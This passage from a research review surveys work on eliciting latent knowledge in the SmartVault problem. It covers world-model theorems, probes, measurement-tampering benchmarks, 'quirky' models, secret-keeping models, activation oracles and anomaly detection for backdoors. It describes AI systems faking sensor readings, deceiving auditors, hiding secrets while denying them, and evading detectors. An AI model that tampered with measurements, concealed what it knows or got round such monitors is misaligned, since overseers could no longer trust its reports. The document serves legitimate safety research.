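Christiano and colleagues say they use this bound, but their pseudocode draws $z$ from the prediction instead of the later estimate. It also seems to measure the divergence in the opposite direction. Suppose $z$ records the state of the vault in the numerical example, the building carries out plan $x$, and the video shows an empty pedestal. With exact inference, the standard loss is $-\log 0.0059$, or 5.13. Under the pseudocode, the loss is infinite, because nine draws in ten contain a replay, which never shows an empty pedestal. A network can most reliably avoid such losses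 by making every draw of $z$ lead to the same forecast, which means leaving the replay out of $z$ and so giving the reporter little to read. The pseudocode is probably a slip, since the surrounding text describes the standard method.

During its training, the reporter reads a $z$ that comes from the later estimate. When the SmartVault is choosing a plan, there is no later footage, so $z$ has to come from the prediction. The reporter's training carries over only if the two versions of $z$ are similar.

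The bound doesn't depend on how the network arranges information within $z$. For example, if one network stored a number for the replay and a number for the diamond, another could store their sum and difference instead. If the rest of the second network were adjusted to match, the two would have exactly the same loss.

The bound also doesn't reward the network for keeping every fact the owners care about. In the three-variable vault, a replay looks the same whether or not the diamond is there, so a $z$ with only three values (replay, live camera with the diamond, live camera without it) would forecast the footage as well as possible. On any night with a replay, the reporter's best estimate would then be a 5 percent chance that the diamond is there, which is how often it is still there during a replay in that example. A longer video would change this if the recording might run out and reveal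 the pedestal.

### What competent behavior guarantees

One argument that capable systems must contain something like a causal net is based on their performance. Friedl and colleagues built on a theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). The theorem applies to agents that still do nearly as well as possible after someone intervenes on the process that generates their data, for example by changing how often thieves come. If an agent does this across a large enough set of interventions, one can work out an approximate causal model of the process from its policies. The model is exact if the policies are optimal.

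Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider new goals instead of new environments. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent can pursue goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success at each goal is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best achievable. Its choices then determine every transition probability $P$ to within

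$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. In one example, a maintenance robot can succeed either by repairing a machine or by fetching an engineer. If a competent robot chooses the engineer, the repair must be less likely to succeed. The agent's choices across a series of well-chosen pairs of options narrow down the probability of any single step.

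The guarantee is weak for rare events. With 101-step goals and $\delta = 0.1$, the procedure determines a probability of one in ten to within 0.045. For a probability of one in a thousand, the margin is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet the conditions and still be badly wrong about how often cameras replay old footage. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such guarantee holds for agents whose goals are all one step away, because they can behave optimally without learning any transition probabilities.

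An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents could handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to the vault, because the owners need to know a fact that the camera may not reveal. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent must learn about hidden variables when it sees only part of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and to less general agents.

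Even where such a theorem applies, a model that can be recovered from behavior need not be stored in variables that one can read. The questioning procedure would recover the same transition probabilities from a table listing the robot's choice for every goal and every history, although no entry in the table is a probability or stands for a machine. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model. They make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows. The questioner also has to supply the list of states, which for the vault would include "diamond gone, recording playing".

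Adapting to new goals doesn't require full causal knowledge either. If a light and a lock always change at the same moment, an agent can pursue every goal perfectly without its policy revealing which of them controls the other.

One of ARC's fears was that the predictor would be a mass of correlations. The theorems make this less likely in one respect, because a system can't keep performing well through changes that break the correlations it relies on. But the theorems don't make the predictor's knowledge any more likely to be readable, or to be at the level of atoms or of diamonds.

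### Beliefs about hidden states

Researchers have to look inside networks to learn about form. Some have done so using hidden Markov models, which are Bayes nets that represent a sequence of time steps. At each step, a hidden state changes and produces a visible symbol. An observer who knows the rules can use the symbols so far to calculate a probability for each hidden state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

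A simple process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees "10" knows that either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, with equal probability. Both observers therefore give even odds for the next digit. For the digit after that, the first is certain of a 0, while the second gives it a 25 percent chance. An observer who kept only a forecast of the next digit could not tell these two situations apart. In the SmartVault, a recording and a safe diamond can likewise produce the same next frame but different footage an hour later.

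In 2024, Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from processes like this (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*). They then fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the beliefs of an ideal observer. For a process with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered the same fractal from the network's activity. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the recovered fractal collapsed to a point.

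In another process, every third digit records whether the two random digits before it differ. Although many distinct beliefs give the same forecast for the next digit, the network represented them differently. Distances between its internal states matched distances between ideal beliefs closely ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-digit forecasts much less well (0.31). The pattern was missing from the last layer and appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that researchers have found the same geometry in recurrent networks.

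Those networks had trained on nothing else, but Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six ordinary open language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters produced by one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which were newly designed and therefore unlikely to be in the training data. The language models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. A linear map fitted on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested on the other 4,000 recovered the ideal beliefs with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and process. Maps fitted to shuffled or random beliefs recovered almost nothing.

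Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the part of the activity they had identified with their map. Replacing it with an unrelated belief made the forecasts much worse, while their other interventions left the forecasts about as good as before. So the models seem to use these beliefs, which a correlation alone would not show. The smallest model was a partial exception, since on ten of the processes it forecast no better than a rule that looks only at the previous letter.

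Letters from a made-up process are very different from ordinary text, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) steered a language model through eight hidden states arranged in a ring and trained a second model on the first model's text. Researchers could read a belief about the current state from the second model, though it was noisier than an ideal observer's. Much of this belief came from recognizing the current state in the text. Knowing which states follow which added only about 0.08 to the $R^2$.

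These results make ARC's disordered predictor less likely, at least for processes with a handful of hidden states. The networks were trained only to forecast, but they learned to represent something very like the posterior in a Bayes net, in a form that can be recovered with a linear map. A vault has far more hidden state than a three-state process, and nobody has shown that networks learn such representations at that scale.

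The experiments are also easier than ELK because the researchers knew the right answers. They fitted each map to the beliefs of an observer who had the correct model of the process, whereas in the vault the labels come from people whose model may be wrong. Balcells and colleagues also took a network's activity on one process and fitted a map to the beliefs of an observer who wrongly assumed a different version of it. The map worked well when the two versions were similar and poorly when they were dissimilar, though even then it worked better than the relationship between the two sets of beliefs would predict. This suggests that a linear reporter trained on a slightly mistaken observer's beliefs could learn to report those beliefs, as a human simulator would.

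### Good forecasts without Newton's laws

A network can predict very accurately and still lack the variables a scientist would expect it to have. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its $R^2$ was above 0.9999 on systems outside its training data.

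The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a new task) to report the gravitational force on each planet. After learning from 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 other systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The correct formula is Newton's law, which makes force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When the researchers gave a comparison model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the program found Newton's law every time.

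Part of this test may be unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A network that only predicts positions therefore gains little accuracy by computing that mass. ARC's criteria for knowledge exclude such a quantity because the best forecast doesn't depend on it. But distance is visible in the data, and three of the five formulas still omit it.

The same team tested networks trained on the board game Othello, in which a probe had read individual squares. Their networks chose a legal move at least about 90 percent of the time. The researchers then assigned each possible board a random label, fine-tuned the networks on a few examples, and checked whether they treated two games that led to the same board alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.703, while an untrained one scored 0.708. Training on the game made the transformer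 worse at telling different boards apart, with a score of 0.624 against 0.843 for the untrained one.

The networks tended to treat boards as alike if they allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, the result was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board, so the network had kept "enough of" the board to continue the game.

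Unlike a probe, which shows that information is present, this test shows what a network relies on when it learns something new from a small dataset. A reporter trained on human labels would also be learning something new from a small dataset, so I expect the vault's owners would care more about this result.

If a predictor groups worlds by what the camera could show next, it will group worlds where the camera shows a perfect recording with worlds where the diamond is safe. A reporter built on such a predictor will start from that grouping.

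The findings make ARC's disordered predictor more likely, since the orbit network behaved as if it used different rules of thumb for different samples. They also count against the case in which the predictor models the world in terms of physics while its owners use objects, because the orbit network didn't learn the physics even though its data contained nothing else. However, these networks were small and specialized, and a general law would be more useful to a model trained on more varied tasks.

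### What a model can put into words

Some of a language model's internal content may already be in human terms. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for such content in Anthropic's Claude models. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the model's activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. A small push in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand prompts, to say the word now or later. At any point in the text, no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active, and they account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activity.

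This small part matters a great deal for reasoning. When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" shows up in the lens, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

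Other tasks use information without putting it into this form. Given a passage in Spanish, a model whose "Spanish" direction the researchers had exchanged for "French" named Victor Hugo as an author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, a model had to break lines of text at about the right length, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did so, and altering the number directions didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Altering them then changed the answer to 65. (Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the automatic kind of processing to the brain circuits that adjust a reader's posture.)

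The line-length result is a warning for ELK because a predictor could use the fact that a recording will play even if it doesn't represent that fact in any form it could report. The result is also somewhat encouraging, because these models could put a fact into reportable form when someone asked for it. A model can therefore sometimes make a fact it uses reportable without anyone having built a reporter.

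The implications for mismatched concepts are less clear. The experiments make it less likely that language models reason without any human concepts, but this is unsurprising because the models are trained on human writing. A lens with one direction per word can find only concepts that have words. ARC was worried about structures that have no words, and these could lie in the remaining 90 percent of the variance. The lens also identifies what a model is disposed to say, which may be what a person would believe. A predictor that produces video has no vocabulary, so the same method would give directions for pictures instead of words.

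### Whether different networks converge

If separately trained networks tended to arrive at the same concepts, any one network's concepts would be less likely to be disordered in a way peculiar to it, and a translation worked out for one network might help with the next. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models grow and improve, their representations become more alike, even across images and text, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that the usual test is whether two models place the same items close together. For example, two networks agree fairly well about a photograph if six of the ten photographs each represents as most similar to it are the same.

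Researchers still dispute the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the convergence of representations striking but finds no consensus on what they converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes as a challenge on technical grounds. Most of the evidence comes from models of still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the question largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions, as the SmartVault's predictor does.

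*The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that similar structure in two models doesn't establish what either of them represents. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. In the vault, if a state occurs both when there is a diamond and when there is a convincing picture of one, something has to determine whether it represents "diamond" or "diamond or picture". So convergence, if it is real, is evidence against each model being disordered in its own way, but it doesn't favor the owners' concept over a coarser one. Two predictors could both place nights with a perfect recording next to nights with a safe diamond, and the usual test would count that as agreement.

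## Experiments that put the vault problem to neural networks

The vault's owners can't determine from evidence about what predictors represent which reporter they will get from training. Testing a reporter requires cases where appearance and truth differ, and someone has to know the truth to grade the answers. Researchers usually build the deception themselves so that they know the truth. They keep the true labels out of the reporter's training and use them only for grading.

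Many of these experiments measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen genuine case a higher score than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a list, the vault, that contains a Diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" then run a few lines of code each. Three checks, all of which a diamond passes, print the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the vault's description of its own contents.

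The print statements serve as the camera. In one program, the robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has overwritten the functions that report the shine and the contents. The checks for hardness, shine and contents all succeed even though the diamond is gone. This is measurement tampering, which means making sensors report success when the outcome they are meant to measure did not occur.

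The predictor is a 350-million-parameter language model for code, fine-tuned to predict the results of the checks. In place of human labels, the reporter's training uses 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never lead to tampering, so their check results are reliable. Another 20,000 programs also use harder actions. In a tenth of these, all the checks pass even though the diamond is gone, but the reporter's training includes only the check results. The reporter is a classifier, in most of the methods a probe on the predictor's internal activity, and is meant to score real diamonds higher than faked ones.

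The simplest baseline is ARC's first training strategy, which is to train on the trusted programs and hope that the result also gives true answers on the others. The best method uses tampering that fools only some of the checks. For example, if the description mentions a diamond but nothing in the vault is hard enough to be one, somebody has probably interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognize programs with conflicting checks, and it also recognized many programs in which the tampering had fooled all three checks. Its AUROC was 0.93. A second probe, trained to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones on the guess that fakes look stranger, reached 0.91.

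Both did much better than the simple baselines, and about as well on kinds of action that were missing from their training. It is less clear how they compare with a probe trained on the true labels, because no method comes close to it according to the paper's results section, but the summary table lists four that do.

A result of 0.93 is not very reassuring for a building that searches over plans. Roger and colleagues used the unlabeled scores to set a threshold meant to let through 5 percent of the fakes, and the two probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent. At the first rate, a search that came across 1,000 tampering plans would still have 38 to choose from. The experiment used fixed programs, so it did not test a search for code that evades the detector, which Roger and colleagues name as a limitation.

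Roger and colleagues also built three datasets without a vault, and the methods did worse on all of them. For one, GPT-4 wrote stories about AIs with a profit target, some of which deceive the auditor. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the deceptive stories above the honest ones. In another, a program passes its tests but may still be wrong, and no method beat the simplest baselines. That dataset contains no partially successful tampering, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the poor results came from the methods or the data.

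Even the diamond result may be partly due to how a computer generated the programs. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords with random letters, the detectors worked about as well as before, which suggests that the detectors relied more on patterns in the data than on the model's knowledge of code.

The benchmark's grading also leaves out programs in which the diamond stays but at least one check would have succeeded without it, so a detector of diamonds and a detector of tampering can get the same score, although the vault problem distinguishes them. The benchmark has no human observer, so a dishonest reporter only has to predict three checks, which is much simpler than working out what a person would believe. Roger and colleagues fine-tuned small models partly because prompting would probably bring out what humans think about the diamond, an idea very familiar to a model trained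 on human text.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to give both correct and false answers. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model with "Bob" in its prompt accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 41 = 74. The team made 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

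Here the truth of the statement corresponds to the diamond, and the model's answer corresponds to the camera. The labels are the correct answers to Alice's easy questions, and the reporter is a linear probe on one layer of the network. The main test applies the probe to Bob's hard questions, where the model's answers are unreliable.

A probe that reads off what is true and a probe that reads off what the model is about to say fit the labels equally well, because the model's answers are true when the name is Alice. The vault problem has the same ambiguity, with a human's opinion in place of the model's output. When the name changed to Bob, probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's false answer.

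Mallen and colleagues therefore chose a layer without looking at Bob's questions. They took the earliest one where a probe did nearly as well on data like its training data as it did at the best layer. On Bob's hard questions, the best type of probe then had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on true labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best type of probe thus closed about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

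The result depended on details that shouldn't matter to an honest reporter. For one of the models, varying the wording of the questions cut the average share of the gap from 63 to 41 percent, although the model answered about as well as before. Probes that learn without labels, by looking for a direction in which a statement and its negation get opposite values, rarely copied the model's output. But they were less accurate, and training them on all the questions, including the hard ones, made them much worse.

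Fine-tuning rewarded quirky models for true answers for Alice, which encouraged them to compute the truth, whereas the SmartVault's predictor is never rewarded for saying where the diamond is. Mallen and colleagues also knew all the answers and understood everything the model knew about sums or capital cities. *MechELK* (2026) tests a newer method partly on quirky models, but it describes them as a single set of 1,200 factual questions. That doesn't match the 12 datasets, so its figures are hard to compare with the older ones.

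### Reading a secret from a model's activity

Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to keep secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a word that it must never say. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, but they could recover it both by questioning the model and by examining its internals.

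*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extended this to three kinds of secret, adding two kinds of model to the Taboo models. One kind tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. The other follows a hidden instruction, encoded in the prompt, without revealing it.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something that looks much more like ARC's reporter, because it answers questions in English. It is a copy of the language model under study, with additional training. The researchers run the original model on a prompt and record its activity at one layer as a series of vectors. They then give the copy a question that contains placeholders, and add one recorded vector $v$ to the copy's own activity $h$ at each placeholder:

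$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The scaling makes the added vector, whatever its source, as large as the existing activity. The copy then answers a question such as "What is the secret word?"

The copies learned to do this from about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions given to the model, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the recorded passage. No example came from a model with a secret. Training took ten hours on a single processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the reporter took little compute to train, as ARC would require.

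In the secrets experiments, the secret corresponds to the diamond and the model's public statements correspond to the camera. The oracle named the Taboo word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the hidden instructions it scored 59 percent against 52. Other methods only prompt the model, and the best of these had it finish a sentence such as "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the prompting methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

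*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can also take a dishonest shortcut, reconstructing the surrounding text from the recorded activity and then answering from the text alone. This is close to what a human simulator does, since the oracle's answers draw only on what anyone could have read. Such an oracle would look good on most questions, which makes oracles hard to evaluate.

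Karvonen and colleagues tested for the shortcut with 100 invented people. They fine-tuned models on hundreds of texts about each person's tastes, then recorded the models' activity on prompts as short as "My name is Maria Silva". An oracle that only reconstructed that sentence couldn't identify her favorite food. In the open models, accuracy on questions about people's tastes rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with it, and in Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 percent. The oracles therefore extracted some information that wasn't in the prompt, but not much.

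The models under study may be part of the problem. They could answer over 80 percent of open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The hidden instructions are weaker evidence against the shortcut, because the prompt contains them in Base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. An oracle that reconstructed the prompt might also decode them.

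An owner who relied on an oracle would also often get confident wrong answers, because the oracle's training never taught it to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes the problems to parts of the training data and suggests feeding in activity from several layers at once, among other changes, but says these would probably solve the problems only in part. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of a separate reader, so that the persona can draw on the model's internal states directly. ARC had worried about reporters that share this much with the predictor, because they also share its model of what people say.

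These models hide secrets because their makers trained them to, whereas the vault's predictor isn't hiding anything and its owners just don't know how to read it. The makers also chose secrets that are easy to put into words. The model learned the word "moon" from people, so nobody has to work out what it corresponds to in a foreign ontology.

### Asking for a better judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* changes the training data and leaves the network's internals alone. Each training example includes a description of whoever judged it. After training, the developers give the network a description of a better judge than any they had. The vault's owners could label some answers "from a viewer with one camera" and others "from a viewer with five", then ask for the answer that a viewer who saw everything would give.

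Besides the arithmetic experiment, in which judges rewarded agreement with wrong sums, the researchers ran one on political writing. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on articles with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the slant in each prompt. Then they asked the model for an "unbiased" article, a label it had not seen in training. Even-handed treatment of the issue corresponds to the diamond, the slanted articles correspond to the flawed human labels, and the model acts as its own reporter.

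The method has to beat a model trained on the same articles without labels, and another whose labels were shuffled so that they no longer matched. Those two were even-handed on 49.8 and 49.4 percent of the test pairs, and the model with correct labels on 64.8 percent. The original model, before any of this training, scored 82.0 percent. The labels therefore prevented part of the damage that biased training would have done, which is useful, but the experiment doesn't show that they brought out knowledge the model had been withholding. (One Claude model wrote the training articles and a related one graded the results, so the researchers treat the figures as directional.)

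"Unbiased" also lies between the slants in the training data, so the model only had to find a midpoint, whereas a perfect viewer of the vault would be better than any viewer who labeled an episode. The arithmetic experiment is closer to the vault case because its test judge was stricter than any in training, and the method failed in three of its nine runs. ARC's objection to asking about cameras that nobody had installed would also apply to asking about an imaginary viewer.

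### Whether the diamond appears for the usual reason

By late 2022 ARC was working on a different approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require a translation. ARC starts from a set of nights on which the cameras show a diamond because there is one. On those nights the predictor forecasts a specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it, and it looks the same from minute to minute. ARC wants to explain how the predictor's computation produces this pattern, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast on a new night.

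Suppose the explanation for why the picture stays the same is that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. The owners can then reject the plan without finding "diamond" among the predictor's variables.

Let $f(x)$ measure how strongly the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for the input $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted nights. For a new input $x^*$, ARC asks how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the same causes that make $f$ vary on trusted nights. An unusual input isn't necessarily a problem, since a night of heavy snow may be unlike anything in the data and still lead to a diamond on screen for the usual reasons.

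ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" when it published this plan. False alarms are a problem here, as they were with the gliders, because the diamond can be safe for a partly new reason, such as when the building stops a thief with a device it has never used before.

ARC suggested that researchers begin with backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a planted trigger, so it has two mechanisms and the experimenter knows which one is active. ARC also described a vault on a grid, where a robot can push rocks and a diamond around. Two cameras report the color of what is in front of them, and a pressure plate reports the weight on it. After 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. ARC expected ordinary training to solve ELK in this vault, because nothing about the setup makes the human simulator easier to learn. Solving the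 problem by anomaly detection would be more informative.

Mallen and colleagues ran an early test on their quirky models. They took the outputs of the probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far a new set of outputs $x$ lies from the usual ones, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ records how the outputs vary together. In an invented case with two layers, suppose each output has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. If both outputs are 1, the distance is about 1.0. If one is 1 and the other is −1, each is still ordinary by itself, but the distance is about 4.5 because these layers almost never disagree.

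The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. It was responding at least partly to the model's behavior, because it did worse on the three datasets where Bob's training had changed the model's answers least. One typical probe still scored about 0.8 on those datasets, even though there was little misbehavior to detect, which suggests that Bob's unfamiliar name also helped.

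In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) then tested many features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. These results supersede the more hopeful view from 2023, and Johnston and colleagues recommend such detectors only where the stakes are low.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a newer method that gets closer to ARC's question. The method estimates how well trusted examples account for the model's behavior on a new input, and flags the input if they can't. It doesn't depend on how the model's internal activity looks, so it still works when an attacker has disguised that activity. Its AUROC for detecting backdoors in language models was consistently at least 0.98.

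Backdoors are an easy test, though, because someone added the second mechanism on purpose, and it may have little to do with the rest of the network. By contrast, a predictor that foresees a replayed recording would use much of the same knowledge of cameras and light that it uses on ordinary nights.

### ARC's forecast, and the predictions still untested

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be significantly closer to solving the problem or to clearly understanding what makes it difficult. They didn't say what would count as significant. A year later, ARC had switched from translation to anomaly detection and spent much of its time trying to define what an explanation is. It also thought there was a good chance that nobody could find explanations for the behavior that matters, under this plan or any other.

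That is hard to call significant progress towards a solution. The other half of the forecast was more accurate, since the contest had produced a long list of proposals with specific reasons why each could fail. Friedl and colleagues gave a general proof only in 2026, and it is limited to training that evaluates a model by its behavior.

Experiments have confirmed the claim that labels on easy cases can fit two reporters that disagree on other cases. The most direct evidence comes from quirky models, where the same training data produced probes of both kinds. These models also show that the honest kind is sometimes easy to get. The toy setting allowed for this but gave no reason to expect it.

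ARC's claim about size has been tested much less. If a larger predictor made the honest translation longer, training should increasingly favor the dishonest reporter as models grow. Mallen and colleagues found the opposite among models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, where probes recovered more of the truth from more capable models. This is only mild evidence against the worry, because the facts were simple and better models probably represent such facts more cleanly. The result doesn't address a predictor whose model of the world goes beyond its owners'.

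None of these experiments tests the case that ARC considers hardest, where the predictor has no variable for the diamond. The experimenters could already state each hidden fact, and they had to in order to grade the reporter. ARC's grid offers a possible way around this. To help the model learn how the grid works, ARC would also have it predict the grid's full state, written in a code that people can't read without a key. The experimenters would have the key and could check the reporter's answers, while the people labeling its training data would see only the cameras and the pressure plate.
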